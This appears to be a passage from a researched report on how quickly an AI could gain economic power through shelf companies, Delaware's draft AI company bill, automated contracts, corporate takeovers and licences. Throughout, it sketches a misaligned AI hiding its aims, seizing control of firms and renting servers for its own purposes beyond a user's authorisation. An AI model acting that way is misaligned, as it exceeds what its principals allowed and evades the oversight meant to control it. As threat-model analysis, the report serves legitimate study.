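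Registries treat a company that has been sold as the same company, so it keeps its original registration date. In the UK, new directors must still verify their identity however old the company is, and the company must report a new controlling owner within 14 days. In the United States, a company must tell the IRS about a new responsible person within 60 days.

Changing the company's name requires another filing. Delaware charges at least $214 to amend a corporation's certificate of incorporation, about twice the basic fee for a new corporation. Cogency Global, another filing agent, explains in *Can't get Delaware certificate of good standing on a rush basis* that a pending amendment can also delay the certificate of good standing, which banks often request.

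### A new company and a shelf company compared

Suppose an AI wants a Delaware corporation with a working bank account, and a US resident is willing to be the corporation's owner and director. The AI can form a new corporation or buy one that is five years old. The registration time below comes from Delaware's next-day service. The other times are invented, but plausible for a fairly cautious bank.

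| Step | New company (business days) | Shelf company (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare documents and hire an agent | 1 | 0 |
| Choose a company and check it for debts and lawsuits | 0 | 3 |
| Register the company | 1 | 0 |
| Transfer the shares and appoint the director | 0 | 1 |
| Get or update the tax number | under 1 hour | can wait until later |
| Bank review | 20 | 20 |
| Bank's questions about the change of owner | 0 | 5 |
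| Total | 22 | 29 |

Buying a shelf company takes seven days longer than registering a new one and probably costs thousands of dollars more. Even if the bank asked no extra questions, buying would take two days longer. The bank takes up 20 of the new company's 22 days.

If the AI prepares the documents 100 times faster and pays for one-hour registration, the new company's total falls from 22 business days to a little over 20. A bank that took two days instead of 20 would save nine times as much time.

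The comparison would change in a country with a slow registry. If registration took 150 business days and everything else stayed the same, the new company would take 171 days and the shelf company would still take 29. This assumes that somebody has a suitable company to sell and that the change of owner doesn't have to go through the same registry. If it did, much of the shelf company's advantage could disappear.

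### Merging into a listed shell

A more expensive version of the same idea is to merge with a listed shell, a company with publicly traded shares but little or no business. The owners of a private company merge it into the shell and receive most of the shares in return. They then control a public company without an ordinary share offering, which can take many months. The merger may take only weeks or a few months.

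US stock exchanges began to restrict this route after a series of accounting scandals, many of them at Chinese companies that had gone public through such mergers. In November 2011 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved rules that require a merged company to trade elsewhere for at least a year before it can list on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. Before listing, it must also keep its share price above a minimum and file its reports on time, including audited accounts for a full financial year that began after it disclosed the details of the merger.

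The need for audited accounts covering a full financial year after the merger can make the wait much longer than a year. If a company that uses the calendar year for its accounts completes its merger in February 2027, its first full financial year after that would be 2028. The audited accounts would come out in early 2029, about two years after the merger.

A merged company can lawfully skip the waiting rules if it raises at least $40 million in a public offering that an investment bank has committed to buy. An AI with a business that investors wanted might manage that, but the bank would first investigate the company and put its own money at risk. While a company waited, its shares could still trade in less regulated markets. The rules therefore delay access to the main exchanges and the investors who buy there, but control of the company passes as soon as the merger closes.

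## What an AI may own, manage and sign, and how long contracts take

Forming a company gives an AI a legal entity to act through but does not make the AI its owner. In April 2026 a small shop called Andon Market opened in San Francisco, with an AI agent named Luna deciding on stock, prices and daily operations. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Luna also hires employees. None of this required a change in the law. The stock and the employment contracts legally belong to the business behind the shop. Luna has only practical control, for as long as the people running the experiment allow it.

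No legal system treats an AI as a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the EU consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", but this never became law. Idaho passed a law ruling out personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law.

A human or an organisation must therefore hold each right. If an AI earned $1 million by writing software, the money would normally belong to the account holder, and the AI could not claim it in court.

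### Companies with no members

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a gap in US law could let software control a company that has no members. An LLC's members are its owners, and most states let them write nearly all of its rules in an operating agreement. In Bayern's example, a person forms an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then leaves the company. If the LLC survives with no members, it can still own property and make contracts under the software's direction. The law would recognise only the LLC as a person, but in practice the software would have most of the benefits of legal personhood.

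The argument works only if the company survives after its last member leaves. Under the uniform LLC act, which many states have used as a model, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed that reading in 2018. The reading is awkward because the act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and it is odd for one to continue after they have all left. Under Delaware's LLC law, a company that loses its last member generally dissolves unless someone arranges a replacement, usually within 90 days. No court seems to have ruled on a company of this kind.

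Even if Bayern is right, such a company would struggle to open a bank account, because it could not name a human who controls it. An ordinary company with a cooperative human owner would be quicker and much less likely to end up in court.

### Would AI-run companies be easier or harder to police?

Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, accepted Bayern's argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that companies with no human controllers would prosper first and most in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities. Software running a criminal business wouldn't risk prison as a person would, but it would have no similar advantage over human-run firms in lawful trade.

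LoPucki also doubted that governments could stop it, because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for the fees. The last point looks stronger now than it did in 2018. In June 2026, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, called the prospect of a new type of company for AI agents "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to the news outlet Spotlight Delaware. The prediction about crime, however, rests on reasoning about incentives, and there is no record of such companies to test it against. LoPucki also gives little weight to the money and computing power that software could lose.

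In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) base the opposing argument on that potential loss. They begin with an imaginary home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult several other companies' AI systems, and three months later the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one made the decision. The law can't hold anyone responsible without identifying both the human behind the action and the AI system that took it.

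One proposal is an "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Owners would have to disclose their identity, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on a public record. Every official action would carry a digital certificate unique to that A-corp, so a supplier could check in seconds whether an order was genuine. If an AI used the certificate, the A-corp could not avoid liability by blaming a rogue subagent.

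The certificate deals with the first question. To answer the second, Arbel and colleagues start from the fact that AI systems need resources, above all computing power, to achieve almost any goal. Whoever managed an A-corp would have a strong reason to share control only with systems with the same goals, because others might waste or steal the A-corp's assets. Badly managed A-corps would run out of money. Over time, they argue, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with stable goals, and courts could influence it by threatening its assets, even if none of the AI systems inside it cared about the law.

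This could work well on an AI that expects to need its property for years. An AI that expected to take over within months would have much less to fear from a lawsuit that took longer. The threat also applies only to assets that courts can find and seize. If the scheme were voluntary, a misaligned AI could stay outside it, and Arbel and colleagues think the law may eventually have to make A-corps mandatory for capable agents.

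LoPucki disagrees with Arbel and colleagues less than it seems, because they are discussing different kinds of company. LoPucki's worst case is a company whose controller nobody can identify, while Arbel and colleagues' A-corp has a registered human owner. Most of LoPucki's objection would still apply to a law that let AI systems run companies without requiring those companies to disclose their owners.

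### Delaware's draft bill

Delaware has come closest to putting something like an A-corp into law. After the legislature passed a resolution on the subject in 2025, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to design a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies can get exemptions from some rules. The resulting draft bill of 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC.

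An AIC would have an AI agent as its manager and exactly one member. The member would have to put in enough cash to meet a minimum set by the Secretary of State, and add more whenever the company fell short. Creditors could enforce this duty. In return, the member would not normally be liable for what the company did. This protection would not cover a member who used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, let it operate outside its stated purpose or, in some cases, left it short of capital.

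The general rules allow a human to be the member, but only an organisation formed in Delaware could apply for the trial. A person with an idea for an AIC would therefore have to register an ordinary company first. The application would then go through these steps:

1. The applicant describes the test, its risks and how it would end. It also shows that it has enough capital and swears that it can shut the AI agent down.
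2. The Secretary of State's office has 10 business days to check the application, consult other agencies and make a recommendation.
3. A committee decides within 30 calendar days of filing. It has ten voting members, including the Attorney General and the Chief Justice or their stand-ins, and approval takes six votes.
4. If the committee approves, the applicant files a certificate to form the AIC.

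The committee could extend the 30 days once, by up to 30 more, and could agree with the applicant on an extension of up to 60. The wording doesn't settle whether both extensions could apply to the same case. If they could, a decision might take 120 days. Under the draft, an application would not be approved automatically if the committee missed its deadline, so the 30 days could prove as optimistic as England's statutory deadline for planning decisions. The applicant could not appeal a refusal.

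Once admitted, the AIC could do any lawful business except banking for up to 24 months. It would have to tell each business partner that it was a temporary test and that Delaware did not endorse it. It could test its product only with other organisations, because the draft's definition of a counterparty leaves out individuals. If the Secretary of State had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken the rules or was about to, they could suspend the test immediately or order the company dissolved. The whole programme would end after 30 months.

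Under the bill, only the member, not the AI manager, could start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, described the AI's powers more broadly, telling Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could do just about anything, including filing lawsuits. The member could also retrain the AI, replace it or dissolve the company, so an AIC would not give an AI secure control of its assets.

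### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail and that AI agents would move their business offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They would rather give each agent a legal identity, so that people it harms have someone to sue. Both have an interest in the bill, since John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the private side of the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez would chair the committee. But *How to Count AIs* makes much the same point about giving victims someone to sue.

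Critics focus on the protection for owners. James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to ask for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. TechSpot also reported that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considered the protection too generous and poorly justified. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the structure would protect owners from liability at all.

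As of 19 November 2026 nobody had introduced the bill, and a state representative on the drafting subcommittee expected no action before 2027. It also needs a three-fifths majority in each house because it would impose a tax. If it passed at the end of June 2027, when the legislature's regular session closes, and officials took the full six months allowed to start the programme, the first AIC could get its approval in late January 2028, or around the end of April if the committee used 120 days. Estimates of how soon an AI could use this route should therefore include the year or more before the programme starts, as well as the 30 days for approval.

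An ordinary Delaware LLC that an AI runs in practice makes a useful comparison:

| | Ordinary LLC | AIC under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time to form | One hour, for an extra $1,000 | Up to 30 days, or perhaps 120, and then registration |
| Who must agree | The registry, if the form is correct | Six of ten committee members |
| Owners | Any number of people or organisations | One Delaware organisation |
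| Lifetime | No fixed end | Up to 24 months of testing |

Thirty days is 720 times as long as an hour. The AIC route can't be faster than forming an ordinary Delaware organisation, because the applicant must already have one. It would mainly attract owners who want protection from liability or an exemption from some rule. A misaligned AI trying to save time would have little reason to choose it, and the disclosures would draw attention to what it was doing.

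### Why an AI can already sign for its user

An AI doesn't need an AIC to make contracts. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can make valid contracts with each other or with a person, even if no human knew about or reviewed what the software did. A similar federal rule, which also applies in New York, requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind.

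The official comments on the 1999 act treat software as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might act autonomously and left courts room to adapt. So far, courts and tribunals have been reluctant to let users blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about refunds, and ordered the airline to pay.

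In July 2024 the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that.

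A Singapore case shows that courts may enforce a deal even when its terms are surprising. In April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the trading firm B2C2, which had profited from them, sued. In February 2020 the Court of Appeal decided in B2C2's favour, after examining what the programmer had known when writing the software. It therefore took nearly three years to settle whether contracts that the programs had made almost instantly were binding.

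These rules make it easy for an AI to sign contracts, but they give the rights under those contracts to its user. Suppose a firm lets an AI system buy office supplies, and the system rents servers for its own purposes instead. The firm might have to pay for the servers, at least until somebody noticed the invoice. As the legal customer, the firm could then ask the provider to shut them down.

### From minutes to months

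Renting an ordinary cloud server takes minutes. The customer opens an account, enters a payment card and accepts standard terms, usually without anyone at the provider reviewing the deal. An AI acting for an established customer could rent one almost as fast as the website responds.

Large amounts of computing power take longer to rent. Cloud providers often let new accounts use few or none of the most powerful AI chips. Customers have to request a higher limit, and staff may take days to respond and can refuse. For a very large order, the customer normally has to talk to a sales team, commit to spending for a year or more, and sometimes wait until the provider has enough chips. The standard terms also generally let the provider suspend an account quickly if it suspects abuse.

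Negotiated contracts involve more people. A supplier that offers credit wants to know whether the buyer can pay. A customer that will share data wants its security team to review the seller. Lawyers negotiate who pays if something goes wrong, and then managers or a board must approve the result. Some of these checks require a track record. Large customers often ask software suppliers for a "SOC 2 Type 2" report, in which an auditor tests whether security controls worked over a period of time. That period is commonly three to twelve months, so a supplier founded last week can't have a report yet.

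Good public data on how long contracts take is scarce. Companies that sell contract software often quote averages of three or four weeks, but they benefit from making contracts look slow, and an average that mixes confidentiality agreements with factory leases is little help in predicting how long a particular deal will take. Pentagon contracts related to weapon systems are at the slow extreme. The US Government Accountability Office examined 129 of them in 2018 and found that the time from inviting offers to awarding the contract ranged from less than a month to more than four years.

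### What AI negotiation has changed

The most informative trial comes from Walmart. In 2021 its Canadian business used a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate with 89 suppliers of things such as shopping carts and fleet services. The *Harvard Business Review* published the results in 2022. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%, and saved Walmart 1.5% on average. The negotiations took 11 days on average.

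The chatbot could answer in seconds, so it must have spent nearly all of those 11 days waiting for people. The suppliers already knew Walmart, which probably removed most of the need for credit checks. A new company with no reputation should expect a longer wait, and perhaps no reply. The trial is five years old, and today's AI systems negotiate much better, but a sales manager can still leave a more persuasive offer unread over a weekend.

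Delays shrink much further when both sides use AI. In 2023 the legal software company Luminance demonstrated two AI systems negotiating a confidentiality agreement in minutes, with people needed only to sign it. Confidentiality agreements are about the easiest contracts to automate, since most are similar and little money changes hands. Still, the demonstration eliminated the main delay in Walmart's trial.

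In a hypothetical negotiation, a contract goes through five rounds of changes, and each side takes three business days per round. The other company then needs 20 business days for security checks and approvals.

- With people on both sides, the contract takes 30 days of negotiation and 20 of checks, or 50 in total.
- With an instant negotiator on one side, it takes 35 days.
- With instant negotiators on both sides, it takes just over 20.

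The AI could also get close to 20 days on its own by accepting the other company's standard terms unchanged. A human buyer might refuse bad terms, but an AI that cared more about speed than price could accept them. Paying in advance would often remove the credit check as well. Both steps require money and a willingness to accept a worse deal, but not unusual intelligence. The other company might wonder why a new customer was in such a hurry.

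One to three months seems a reasonable guess for a first substantial contract with a company that has never heard of the buyer, though it could take much less or much more time. The guess should be lower if the buyer has many possible suppliers, because an AI could negotiate with 50 of them at once and sign with whichever finished first. However, suppliers that use the same credit-checking service might all turn it down.

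## Taking control of an existing company

A new company has no staff, equipment, customers or track record. An AI acting through a company with a cooperative human owner could get all of these at once by taking over an established firm. A takeover can last from a few days to several years, depending mostly on whether the people now in control want to sell.

| Route | Who must agree | Minimum wait under US law |
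|---|---|---|
| Buying a small private firm | Its owners | Usually none |
| Written consent: holders of a majority of the votes sign a decision instead of meeting | Those holders | None at a private firm, 20 days at a listed one |
| Friendly merger | The board, then a shareholder vote | Usually about 20 business days' notice of the vote |
| Tender offer: the buyer offers to buy shares directly from shareholders | Enough shareholders, and often the board | 10 or 20 business days |
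| Vote to replace directors | Shareholders | Usually until the next annual meeting |
| Buying assets from a bankrupt company | A judge | 21 days' notice, unless the judge shortens it |

Negotiation comes on top of these waits, and government reviews can add much more.

### A small private firm

To buy all the shares of a private company, the buyer needs every shareholder to join the agreement, according to Chambers' *Corporate M&A 2026*, a guide for lawyers. A company with one owner needs only one seller's signature, but if there are 40 shareholders, any one of them can delay the sale. The buyer can instead purchase only the assets it wants, though landlords and customers may then have to agree to transfer their contracts.

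The table below gives invented but plausible times for buying a 20-person computer-hosting firm from its only owner for $5 million.

| Step | Ordinary buyer (business days) | AI buyer (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| The owner considers the approach and agrees a price | 15 | 12 |
| The buyer checks accounts, debts and contracts | 20 | 10 |
| Both sides agree the purchase contract | 10 | 5 |
| The landlord and main customers consent | 15 | 15 |
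| The parties sign, pay and appoint new directors | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 61 | 43 |

The AI saves 18 days, or about 30%. It could read the firm's documents in an hour, but the owner's accountant would still have to find them. None of the remaining 43 days is a mandatory waiting period. A buyer who skipped the checks and completed the purchase without waiting for consents could finish in 18 days, but would risk discovering a lawsuit afterward or losing the lease. If the owner were desperate to sell, the purchase might take less than a week.

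A buyer who owns most of a company's votes can take control very quickly by written consent. Under Delaware law, majority holders can normally replace the directors by signing and delivering a document, unless the company's certificate of incorporation rules this out. At a private firm, this can take minutes. A listed company must send the other shareholders an information statement at least 20 calendar days before the decision takes effect, and many listed companies don't allow written consent at all.

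### A listed company whose board agrees

In a friendly merger, the buyer negotiates an agreement with the board, both sides sign it, and the shareholders vote. According to Chambers, the shareholder meeting typically takes place 20 business days after the company mails the documents, and the deal closes that day or the next. At least 20 business days before the date that determines who can vote, the company must also ask brokers how many of their customers hold its shares. In September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) proposed cutting this notice period to five business days, but it still had to collect public comments before adopting the change.

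A tender offer avoids the shareholder vote. For decades, US rules required these offers to stay open for at least 20 business days. Brady, Breheny and colleagues explain in *SEC Allows Shortened Tender Offer Periods* (2026) that since 16 April some offers can close after 10. To qualify, an offer must be for all the shares, in cash, at a fixed price and under an agreement with the target company, so hostile offers don't qualify. If a competing bid appears, the minimum goes back to 20 business days.

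Suppose a US company wants to buy a listed US firm for $2 billion, the firm's board is willing, and the deal raises no competition concerns. These times are in calendar days, and those for negotiation and preparation are invented.

| Stage | Cash tender offer | Merger vote |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate with the board | 30 | 30 |
| Prepare and file the documents | 7 | 14 |
| Wait before mailing final documents | 0 | 10 |
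| Shareholders decide, while the antitrust wait runs | 15 | 28 |
| Complete the purchase | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 83 |

The tender offer in the fourth row takes 15 days because of antitrust law. The offer itself lasts ten business days, or about 14 calendar days, so the 15-day antitrust wait for cash tender offers now ends slightly later if both start together.

An AI that prepared the documents in one day would cut the totals to 47 and 70 days. If it also halved the negotiation, the totals would fall to 32 and 55 days. But the AI can only shorten the negotiation so far, because the board's members have to read the proposal and usually want an investment bank's opinion on the price. In the merger column, the law and the usual notice period account for 38 of the 83 days, and the AI can't shorten those.

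Real deals tend to be much slower. Chambers gives 30 to 60 days from signing to closing for cash tender offers, compared with 23 in the example. McKinsey's *Decoding deal delays* reports that the median time from signing to closing for acquisitions in general rose to about 6.4 months between 2005 and 2024, and names regulatory scrutiny as a primary cause. Bain puts the time from announcement to closing at roughly seven months for deals above $10 billion. M&Community's *Why M&A timelines keep growing, and what might finally speed them up* (2026) reports a longer average, 264 days in 2025, but covers only transactions managed through one vendor's online document store. Sellers open such stores well before signing, so that figure probably includes much of the negotiation.

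Planned closing dates are also unreliable. BCG found that about 40% of deals missed theirs, and that almost two thirds of the late deals, or about a quarter of all deals, took at least three months longer than planned.

A buyer can also lose a company after signing a merger agreement. Netflix had signed one with Warner Bros. Discovery, but Paramount's cash offer of $31 a share displaced it in 2026 (White & Case, 2026).

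### Government reviews and the sizes that avoid them

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies in large US deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait before closing. The wait is normally 30 days, or 15 for cash tender offers and many purchases out of bankruptcy. Officials can end it early, but *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026), by Dechert, a law firm that tracks merger investigations, finds that they do so far less often than before 2021.

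If officials are worried about competition, they issue a "second request" for documents and data. Ordinarily, they then have 30 days after the companies substantially comply to finish their review, as Mondaq's *FTC Announces 2026 Revised Thresholds and Filing Fees for HSR Filings* explains. Compliance can take months because companies may have to search millions of files. An AI could do much of that work in days, but it could not speed up the officials' own reading, and they often ask for extra time.

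Dechert's *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026) reports that significant US merger investigations lasted 9.9 months on average in the first half of 2026. It advises companies to allow another 6 to 12 months if they want to fight a refusal in court. The Justice Department now offers a quicker option, in which companies first hand over documents on the issues most likely to determine the outcome. About five weeks later, officials decide whether to close, narrow or continue the investigation.

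Few deals reach an in-depth investigation. Dechert counts nine significant investigations that the agencies concluded in those six months, excluding in-depth reviews that ended without a public result. By comparison, companies notified the agencies of 202 transactions in October 2026 alone (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260*). An AI buying its first company would own no competitors of that company, so it would probably face only the 15- or 30-day wait, not the ten-month investigation. It could face a longer review once it started buying competitors. On 13 November the FTC and 13 states announced a lawsuit to stop Covetrus from buying another veterinary supplier, MWI, for $3.5 billion.

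No US merger notification is necessary if the buyer will hold $133.9 million or less of the target's shares and assets. Above $535.5 million, the companies must notify whatever their size unless an exemption applies, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*. Between those amounts, the requirement depends on the size of the two sides. Saul Ewing's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 Hart-Scott-Rodino Threshold Increases* (2026) gives the size thresholds as $267.8 million and $26.8 million, which broadly means that one side must have annual sales or assets of at least the higher amount and the other at least the lower.

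The $5 million hosting firm is far below all of these thresholds, so buying it would avoid the notification and the wait. However, Illinois Lawyer Now's *New Federal Premerger Filing Thresholds Set* (2026) notes that the agencies have shown they will challenge deals too small to report.

The European Commission mainly reviews deals in which the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million a year in the EU. It also reviews some smaller deals spread across several countries. Other deals may still need approval from national authorities. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review, or 35 if the companies offer concessions, and generally another 90 working days for an in-depth review.

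Those deadlines leave out much of the wait. Dechert describes two EU cases from 2026 in which the formal review took the standard 35 working days, or seven weeks, but about 7.8 months passed between announcement and decision. The companies had signed in October 2025 and did not formally notify the Commission until April. Companies usually spend such months discussing drafts with officials, so a fast applicant might save some of that time. In-depth EU cases averaged 15.5 months in 2025, although 90 working days is only about four months. A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?* notes that authorities often pause the deadline in complex cases. It reports an average of 18 working days for simple cases across the jurisdictions surveyed.

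Foreign buyers of US businesses may also need clearance from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews deals for threats to national security. The committee has 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide, for a total of up to 105 days. The committee can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and the parties can withdraw and file again, which restarts these periods. Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 but did not complete the purchase until June 2025, after one president had blocked it and the next had ordered a new review.

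The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has no minimum deal size, so a foreign buyer of even a tiny firm with sensitive technology may have to file. CFIUS does not review purchases by American companies with American owners. In some industries, any change of owner needs approval. For example, anyone buying a bank for its licence needs the banking regulators' consent, however small the bank is.

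Government attitudes can change how long an acquisition takes more than any applicant can. American Banker's *The largest bank M&A deals are now the fastest to close* reports that US bank deals worth $100 million to $500 million closed in an average of 130 days in 2026, down from 223 in 2024.

### Musk and Twitter, 2022

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed US company must report it publicly. Since February 2024, investors who may seek control have had five business days to do so. The deadline was ten days when Elon Musk was buying Twitter shares in 2022. He missed it, and had bought about 9% of the company by the time he disclosed his stake on 4 April. The SEC later sued him over the delay.

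On 14 April 2022, Musk offered to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. He and the board signed an agreement only 11 days later, on 25 April. They moved this quickly partly because he gave up the usual inspection of the company's records. The US antitrust waiting period ended on 2 June.

In July Musk tried to withdraw, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. Shareholders approved the deal on 13 September, and it closed on 27 October, 185 days after signing. That is close to McKinsey's median, but the deal took that long largely because Musk changed his mind. He dismissed the chief executive on the day it closed and soon became the only director.

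Elon Musk had one of the world's largest fortunes, made a simple cash offer for Twitter and chose not to check its accounts, but he still had to wait 38 days after signing for the antitrust waiting period to end. An AI negotiating in his place could have saved at most the 11 days between the offer and the agreement.

### When the board says no

The day after Musk's offer, Twitter's board adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it prohibitively expensive to buy more than a certain share of a company, often 15%, without the board's approval. If someone crosses the limit, every other shareholder can buy new shares at a steep discount.

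If a hostile bidder owns 150 of a company's 1,000 shares and the other holders each buy one new share for every share they own, the total rises to 1,850 and the bidder's stake falls from 15% to about 8%. A board can usually adopt a poison pill that allows this in a day, without asking shareholders, so bidders almost never cross the ownership limit that triggers it.

The board can also cancel the pill, so a determined bidder tries to replace the directors with people who will. A staggered board slows this down because only about a third of the directors face election each year, rather than all of them as on an ordinary board, so the bidder needs two annual meetings to win a majority. That takes more than a year even if the first meeting is only months away, and nearly two years if the bidder has just missed one.

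Air Products, an industrial gas company, faced both defences when it tried to buy its rival Airgas. It publicly offered $60 a share in February 2010. In September, Airgas shareholders elected all three of Air Products' candidates to the nine-member board and voted to hold the next annual meeting in January 2011, only four months later. That would have given Air Products an early chance to win a majority of the board.

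Delaware's Supreme Court struck down the early meeting in November 2010 because it would have cut short the other directors' terms. Air Products raised its offer to $70 a share, but the three new directors agreed with the rest of the board that this was too low. On 15 February 2011, another Delaware court let the board keep its poison pill, and Air Products gave up the same day, just over a year after making its bid public. Nearly five years later, Airgas agreed to sell itself to Air Liquide for $143 a share.

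An AI could have written all of Air Products' filings in an afternoon, but it would still have had to wait for the second annual meeting. Most of the largest US companies have dropped staggered boards, but many smaller and recently listed ones have them.

Would-be buyers often give up much sooner. In April 2026 the head of United Airlines confirmed that he had approached American Airlines about a merger. American refused to discuss it, and United dropped the idea, according to White & Case's *US Public M&A · H1 2026* (2026).

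### Winning board seats with very few shares

An investor can also try to change a company's directors without buying the company. On 7 December 2020, a new investment firm called Engine No. 1 began a campaign at ExxonMobil, arguing that the oil company had earned poor returns and lacked a credible plan for shifting away from fossil fuels. The firm owned about 0.02% of Exxon's shares. At the annual meeting on 26 May 2021, 170 days later, its candidates won at least two of the 12 board seats, and Exxon confirmed a third within a week.

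Engine No. 1 succeeded because much larger shareholders agreed with it. The asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each backed some of its candidates, who included experienced energy executives. Exxon had no staggered board, so all 12 seats were up for election at once.

The case is the best precedent for an AI that is short of money but good at persuasion. But three of 12 directors can't give orders to a company, and Engine No. 1 did not choose Exxon's chief executive or gain the right to use its assets. The big funds also knew who was asking for their votes. They might treat a campaign by an unknown company very differently, especially if they suspected an AI was running it.

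The timing of annual meetings also limits how quickly an investor can win board seats. Many listed companies accept nominations only between 90 and 120 days before the anniversary of the previous annual meeting. An investor who is ready just before the deadline might win seats in three or four months, while one who misses it by a day may have to wait about 15 months. Some companies let large shareholders call a special meeting, which can be quicker. The SEC has proposed ending the federal rule that lets shareholders put their own proposals on a company's ballot, but contests over directors don't depend on that rule.

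### Buying out of bankruptcy

A bankrupt company may be willing to sell quickly because it is running out of cash. US rules normally require 21 days' notice of a sale outside the ordinary course of business and a 14-day wait before the judge's approval takes effect, but the judge can shorten or remove both. Many sales take one to three months because the company holds an auction to show creditors that it got a fair price.

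In an emergency, a sale can be very fast. Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Barclays won court approval to buy its main North American business early on 20 September and completed the purchase on the 22nd, a week after the filing. In 2009, General Motors took 39 days to move its best assets into a new company, with US government money.

A buyer can also start by purchasing a troubled company's debt, which may take days or weeks. If the debt is secured on the company's assets, the holder can usually bid the amount it is owed instead of cash. But it must first wait for the company to default, and another bidder may offer more.

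Fast thinking would probably help an AI more in a bankruptcy than in other takeovers, because a company that can't pay its wages values a buyer who can inspect everything overnight and promise to close within days. But the AI would have to wait for a suitable company to fail, and a judge would have to approve the buyer in open court.

### Companies that money can't take over

Some companies issue shares in a way that stops outsiders from buying control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned public share sale, describes an unusually strong version of this.

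Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders will control a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The public can buy only Class A shares.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote in total, however many exist, and that Anthropic can't dilute the founders' voting share by issuing new stock. A bidder who bought every Class A share could still lose a vote 49.9% to 50.1%. A tender offer would therefore fail, as would a campaign like Engine No. 1's if the founders opposed it.

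The founders' share would matter less in two situations. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote it, its votes follow the split among the public's Class A votes. The share also disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, with the trust running the company once enough founders have left. Either way, an outsider who wanted control would have to persuade particular people, which has no published processing time.

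Anthropic's arrangement is extreme, but multiple classes of stock are no longer rare. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Not all of these structures give insiders a majority of the votes, so anyone estimating the time needed to take over a listed company should first check whether its public shareholders can outvote the insiders.

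Share structures restrict only legal control of a company, so they would not limit what an AI system could do with any access it already had to its computers.

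## Licences for banking, telecoms and biotechnology

A company with undisputed legal control of its assets may still need a licence to use them. A licence is a regulator's permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. In the United States, a company needs one to take deposits, run a mobile network or sell a new medicine. Getting a licence can take longer than buying a company. The first full-service national bank to open in five years did so about eight months after applying. SpaceX waited 16 months for approval of its Starlink network, and most new medicines need years of trials before a company can apply to sell them. But a company can often get what it wants much sooner by becoming a customer or partner of a licensed firm.

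### Why regulators look beyond the paperwork

An insured bank can lend out savers' money, which it gets cheaply because the US government guarantees each depositor up to $250,000. A mobile operator can use frequencies that nobody else in the area may use. Money helps an applicant get these rights, and the government auctions some frequencies. But even a rich company breaks the law if it takes deposits or operates a powerful transmitter without a licence.

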